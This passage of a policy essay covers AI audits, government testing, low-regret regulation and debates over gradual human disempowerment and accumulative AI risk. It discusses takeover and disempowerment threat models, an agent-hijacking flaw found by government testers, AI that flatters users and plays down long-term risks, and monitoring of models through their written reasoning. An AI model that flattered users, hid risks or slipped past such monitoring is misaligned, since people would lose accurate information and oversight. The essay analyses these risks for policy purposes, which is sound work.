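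AI audits also lack established methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and would take years to create. The EU had the same problem when its high-risk rules were due to start before anyone had written the technical standards. A legislature could instead fund the development of methods first and make audits compulsory once enough qualified auditors exist. Even a good audit is of limited use if the company can keep the findings secret.

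Governments also need staff who can understand the results and run their own tests. Thalidomide stayed off the American market because Frances Kelsey could see that the evidence was poor. In 2025, staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI reported that an attack using these flaws could take control of the agent's session about half the time, and that the company fixed them within one business day. The case shows that government testers can find flaws a company has missed, though not how often they do.

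The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, very little compared with the billions developers spend on training. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI monitor how far AI is automating AI research and let its evaluators request developers' internal figures. Officials could then notice an acceleration before it showed up in released models.

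### What both camps support

Many of these measures make sense whether AI progress stays gradual or not. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on a fairly long list:

- Developers should have to be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check AI systems during training and at the end of it.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, and independent researchers who test AI for safety.
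- Governments should build up technical expertise, evaluate models themselves and coordinate defences that AI companies can't provide.
- People should fund research on alignment, meaning training AI to behave as people intend, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders learn to use it.
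- Governments should watch for rapid AI self-improvement in secret.

The two camps support these measures for different reasons. The *AI 2027* team wants information about AI research because it expects capabilities to grow explosively there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks to prevent this, but still think that secrecy would be dangerous and that openness helps with ordinary risks. The measures can be adopted before this disagreement is settled, because none of them does much damage if either side is wrong.

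Fist, Khan and colleagues took a similar approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, after AI company employees called for the means to slow automated AI development.

Choices are hardest when preparing for one future makes the other more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that releasing open-weight models is one such choice. If AI remains a normal technology, open models let hospitals and small firms defend themselves cheaply, let outside researchers study how AI works, and stop a few companies from gaining too much power. But each release also puts more of the technology beyond anyone's control, which is dangerous if AI could become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

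A government cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, though it can change its policy on later ones. This is a good reason to delay a release when tests show a new and dangerous ability, and to use the delay to strengthen defences, as Toner proposes. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the public loses some months of access to one model. The larger difficulty is that the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so a delay imposed by the United States or the European Union would not address most of the problem unless China agreed to something similar.

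A similar conflict arises over who should regulate AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators that partly compete, so that one agency's mistake doesn't affect everything. Someone who fears a runaway AI system would prefer a single authority that can stop a training run within hours, even though nobody else could make up for its mistakes.

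## Could gradual change still end badly?

AI could do permanent damage without a sudden takeover. People might slowly lose influence over economies, governments and cultures that no longer depend on them, or many moderate harms might weaken a society until a shock breaks it. Slow progress may also leave institutions unprepared if it suddenly speeds up again.

### How people could lose influence step by step

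*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from two reasons why institutions serve people. People have explicit ways to control them, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that won't obey.

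The argument has six steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in one role after another, including decision-making, art and companionship.
2. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. A company that refuses to use AI loses business to one that does, and a ministry that refuses falls behind its counterparts abroad.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them. Nobody has to intend this, and no AI system has to seek power.
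4. The explicit controls weaken too. Politicians may rely on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean, and people without wages have less to spend.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies without workers lobby for laws that suit them, a government that lives on those companies' taxes has little reason to refuse, and AI-made media make the arrangement seem natural.
6. Eventually people can't get their influence back.

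The cultural risk is probably the least familiar. Until now, an ideology that stopped its followers from working or raising children has tended to die out with them. If AI ran the economy and produced most of the culture, harmful ideas could spread without that limit.

The argument depends on four premises: institutions serve people largely because they need them, AI will be able to replace people in nearly every role, competition will put anyone who refuses to use it at too great a disadvantage, and votes, laws and property won't protect people once nobody needs them. The loss of influence also has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people must have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, which goes beyond depending on AI. They could still be numerous and well off.

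### Does being needed give people power?

The usual evidence for the first premise comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. According to the "resource curse" hypothesis, rulers who get their money from natural resources have less reason to educate their people or give them rights. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "intelligence curse", proposed by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in which AI has the same effect on advanced economies.

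Political scientists disagree about the original resource curse. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-exporting states tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that growing dependence on resources made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the oil money in a public fund.

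Many Gulf citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far when it claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In Qatar, foreigners hold more than 90% of the jobs and have even less say than the citizens, so a country can depend almost completely on people's work without giving them power. Workers gain influence mainly when they can withhold their labour, for instance because they have the right to strike.

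AI could still change governments' incentives through taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this for the 27 EU countries, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In the main version of the model, automation raises output and wages, but workers get a smaller share of output, and public deficits grow relative to the economy.

Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 40% of their income in tax, while owners of capital receive the other 40% and pay 20%. Tax revenue is then 32% of national income. If the workers' share falls to 50%, revenue falls to 30%. A government could get back to 32% by raising the tax rate on capital income from 20% to 24%.

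This would solve the budget problem, but the government would get about 38% of its revenue from capital instead of 25%. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore recommends that governments tax AI early, while they still have reasons to spend the money on their citizens. An early law would help, but a later government could repeal it.

### Could people vote, own or regulate their way out?

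Tom Davidson makes some of the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies and machines, so they will receive the income. If AI systems somehow earn money of their own, governments can tax it. People will also decide which culture succeeds, because they will pay for it.

Davidson also questions how the most powerful people could lose power. Only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them that they are about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to stop it. Davidson thinks AI is much more likely to concentrate power in a small group than to disempower everyone, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a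 catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose its influence, but it is little comfort to most people. The poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the shares that households hold. They would depend on the state to redistribute income, and so would rely on their votes after losing most of their economic power.

Ownership is also less secure when it is someone's only source of income. A worker who loses their savings can earn more money, but someone who lives entirely on shares depends on the state to keep enforcing their property rights.

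Kulveit replies to objections of this kind in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025). People who hear that AI will weaken workers often answer that the state will redistribute income. If the state may stop responding to citizens, they answer that democratic culture will prevent this, and if culture may change too, they return to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems would be under the same pressure at the same time. This is a good argument against relying on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all three will fail. In many countries they start out fairly healthy, and they could strengthen one another as well as weaken one another.

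The two disagree most about whom AI would serve. Davidson imagines leaders with AI assistants that tell them the truth. Kulveit expects companies and governments to build the most capable AI, so it would serve those institutions' interests, which can differ from the interests of the people who nominally run them. For example, a minister's AI might obey the ministry and still reduce the minister's role to signing documents.

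The British monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power. Every act of Parliament still needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. But monarchs didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. This is a reason to doubt that today's leaders would lose power without noticing.

Davidson also argues that people can wait and respond to the problem when it appears, with the help of better AI. That is reasonable for changes people can see and reverse, but it would fail if people preferred AI that hid the problem. Davidson describes such a future when trying to make the best case for the other side. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, many of whom choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who insist on the truth start fewer AI companies and control a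 shrinking share of the economy.

### Would people fight back?

Past automation didn't end popular influence. In Britain, the right to vote spread from a small minority to nearly all adults while machines took over much of the work in farming and textiles. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Factories had also gathered workers in cities, where they could organise.

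That history is only partly reassuring. Earlier machines replaced people at some tasks and made them more useful at others, so employers and armies still needed millions of people. If AI could do nearly every job, including policing, a general strike would achieve little and a revolution would be much harder.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both *Gradual Disempowerment* and related work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh treat the public as too passive. Both describe feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would limit them. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely. People may also react to AI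 they merely expect. Jedlička calls a sudden break in society caused by such anticipation a "social singularity", and the alarm of September 2026 was a mild example.

The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters, by contrast, won limits on how studios could use AI, largely because the studios couldn't yet make films and television without them. People who want to protect their influence therefore have good reason to act before AI can replace them. Jedlička also warns that resistance could itself be dangerous if a bloc that depends on AI for its living came into conflict with people who had lost theirs.

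### Does the argument need superhuman AI?

The full argument depends on AI being able to outcompete people at almost everything. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz assumes that AI reaches human level and then superintelligence, and notes that the process is "gradual" only compared with the usual takeover scenarios. In a world like Slow Burn, where skilled people are still better at strategy and negotiation, companies and governments would still need them, so disempowerment could hardly get past its first steps.

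Gradual progress could still end with AI outcompeting people at nearly everything. If that took 30 years, institutions would have much longer to respond, but the incentives at the end would be the same. Kulveit accepts that the argument matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first, and adds that gradual disempowerment makes a coup more likely along the way.

Weaker AI could also take away part of people's influence. If junior staff are no longer needed, they lose bargaining power while their managers keep theirs. On the evidence so far, the most plausible bad outcome of a long, gradual path is a partial loss like this, in which power moves to fewer people.

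### How many moderate harms could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The "decisive" route is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse. Unlike gradual disempowerment, in which people quietly lose influence as AI replaces them, the accumulative route doesn't require AI to replace people, and it ends in chaos.

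Kasirzadeh explains the accumulative route with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. AI first causes local problems, such as a wave of fake news or a failure in automated trading. These spread between connected systems and amplify one another. As damage accumulates, each system is less able to recover, until a fairly small shock can push the whole into a different state.

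Moderate harms can multiply. Suppose, for example, that a city has five safeguards, such as backup generators and trusted officials, that can each prevent a breakdown of order during a blackout. If each fails independently 10% of the time, all five fail in one blackout out of 100,000. If years of smaller harms raise each failure rate to 40%, all five fail in about one out of 100. Making each safeguard four times as likely to fail therefore makes a breakdown about a thousand times as likely.

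AI could also make failures less independent. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that many people who consult similar AI systems about important decisions may make the same mistakes at once. If worried depositors all asked the same assistant about the same bank, its answer could start a bank run. But accurate shared advice could stop a panic, so researchers would have to find out when sharing the same advice makes people's decisions worse.

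Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread to democracies, automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

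This trigger, a simultaneous attack on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario therefore supports the claim that weak societies would cope worse, but gives less support to the claim that a modest shock could destroy them.

Kasirzadeh considers an objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but not that the harm would be permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and more than made up the loss the following year. Accumulated harms could plausibly cause a very bad decade, but the evidence that they could cause an unrecoverable collapse is much weaker.

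Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many harms would interact. Kasirzadeh answers that this uncertainty is a reason to monitor the harms. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do. Such a network would be useful even if the worst outcome were only a severe recession.

### Trying to measure disempowerment

The largest direct study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers individuals. The researchers used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for whether they could lead someone to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

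They found a severe potential for any one of these in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It was more common in conversations about relationships and health. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them. Because so many people use AI, even a low rate can affect many of them. A rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

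Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had given feedback on. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Users gave moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains AI to please its users could make the problem worse without meaning to.

The study doesn't measure whether people are losing influence over institutions. Someone might get excellent personal advice from AI and still lose their job and their political influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even when the team's output no longer reflects the values of its human members.

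*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, examines collective influence. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and describes decisions in terms of coalitions. A simple example is a committee of nine that decides by majority, in which AI systems gradually take over seats and always vote together. The table shows how many groups of human members could win a vote even if every AI member opposed them.

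| Seats held by AI | Human groups that can win without AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 256 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |

When AI holds four of nine seats, people still have a majority, but they can overrule the AI only if all five of them agree. They therefore lose nearly all their ability to act without AI before they lose their majority. Real institutions are much harder to describe this way, because an AI adviser without a vote may influence decisions more than an AI with a seat. Moon and Boudreaux note that there are no widely accepted measures of this kind of erosion.

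*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) tests possible measures of skill loss on simulated people. These computer agents face a stream of tasks, choose whether to ask an AI, and gain or lose skill over time. The simulation then checks whether they can still handle unfamiliar problems. It can show whether a measure would detect a loss of skill, but the researchers stress that it isn't a realistic model of human thinking.

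Counting how many people use AI won't settle the question either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may have either more control over their work or less, and suggests interviewing them to find out. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, lists Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister among recent developments. The Albanian government built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, and first used it as a chatbot for public services. Symbolic events like this attract attention and can mislead. It would be more worrying if officials elsewhere quietly stopped checking what their AI recommended.

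### A breakthrough after a quiet period

The Government Office for Science expects developers in the Slow Burn scenario to respond to the slowdown by looking for new model designs. It warns that a successful design could have much larger effects later, when organisations might have had more time to prepare or might be caught off guard.

A new design could also spread quickly because the computers to run it would already exist. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of about 15% in a leading image-recognition contest, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. Its developers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

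Suppose a new method after 2030 needed only a tenth of the computing power for the same result. If the computing power needed otherwise halves every eight months, the new method would deliver about 27 months of ordinary progress at once. Existing safeguards might not work on it. For example, some companies now monitor AI by reading the reasoning it writes down, and a new design might not reason in words.

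There is good evidence that people become complacent in quiet periods. Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that more Americans buy flood insurance in the year after a flood, and that the number then falls steadily back to its old level. In *Learning from History* (2018), Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer examined more than 200 years of financial history and found that unusually calm markets encouraged borrowing and made banking crises more likely.

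Governments also let their preparations lapse. The US government handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

But some institutions use quiet periods well. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its law so officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 it approved its first COVID-19 test about two weeks after its first case. Researchers had also kept working on coronavirus vaccines after MERS, which helped Moderna start human trials nine weeks after scientists published the new virus's genome.

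The Netherlands is a better precedent than South Korea for a future without a crisis, because South Korea had a recent outbreak to learn from. In 2007 the Dutch government asked a committee to plan for rising seas, although no recent flood had forced it to, and the country later passed a law creating a long-term fund for flood protection. But the Dutch had centuries of experience with floods, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI.

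Governments have a mixed record of using time to prepare for AI. By 2025, American government testers had become skilled enough to find flaws that OpenAI had missed. But the EU waited more than three years for the first technical standard for its AI Act, so having time doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well.

Complacency seems more likely unless a law or a protected budget keeps the work going after people lose interest. In Slow Burn, investment cuts have also held back research on AI safety. Governments could make up for this by funding the research when companies cut it, which is also when researchers would be easiest to hire.
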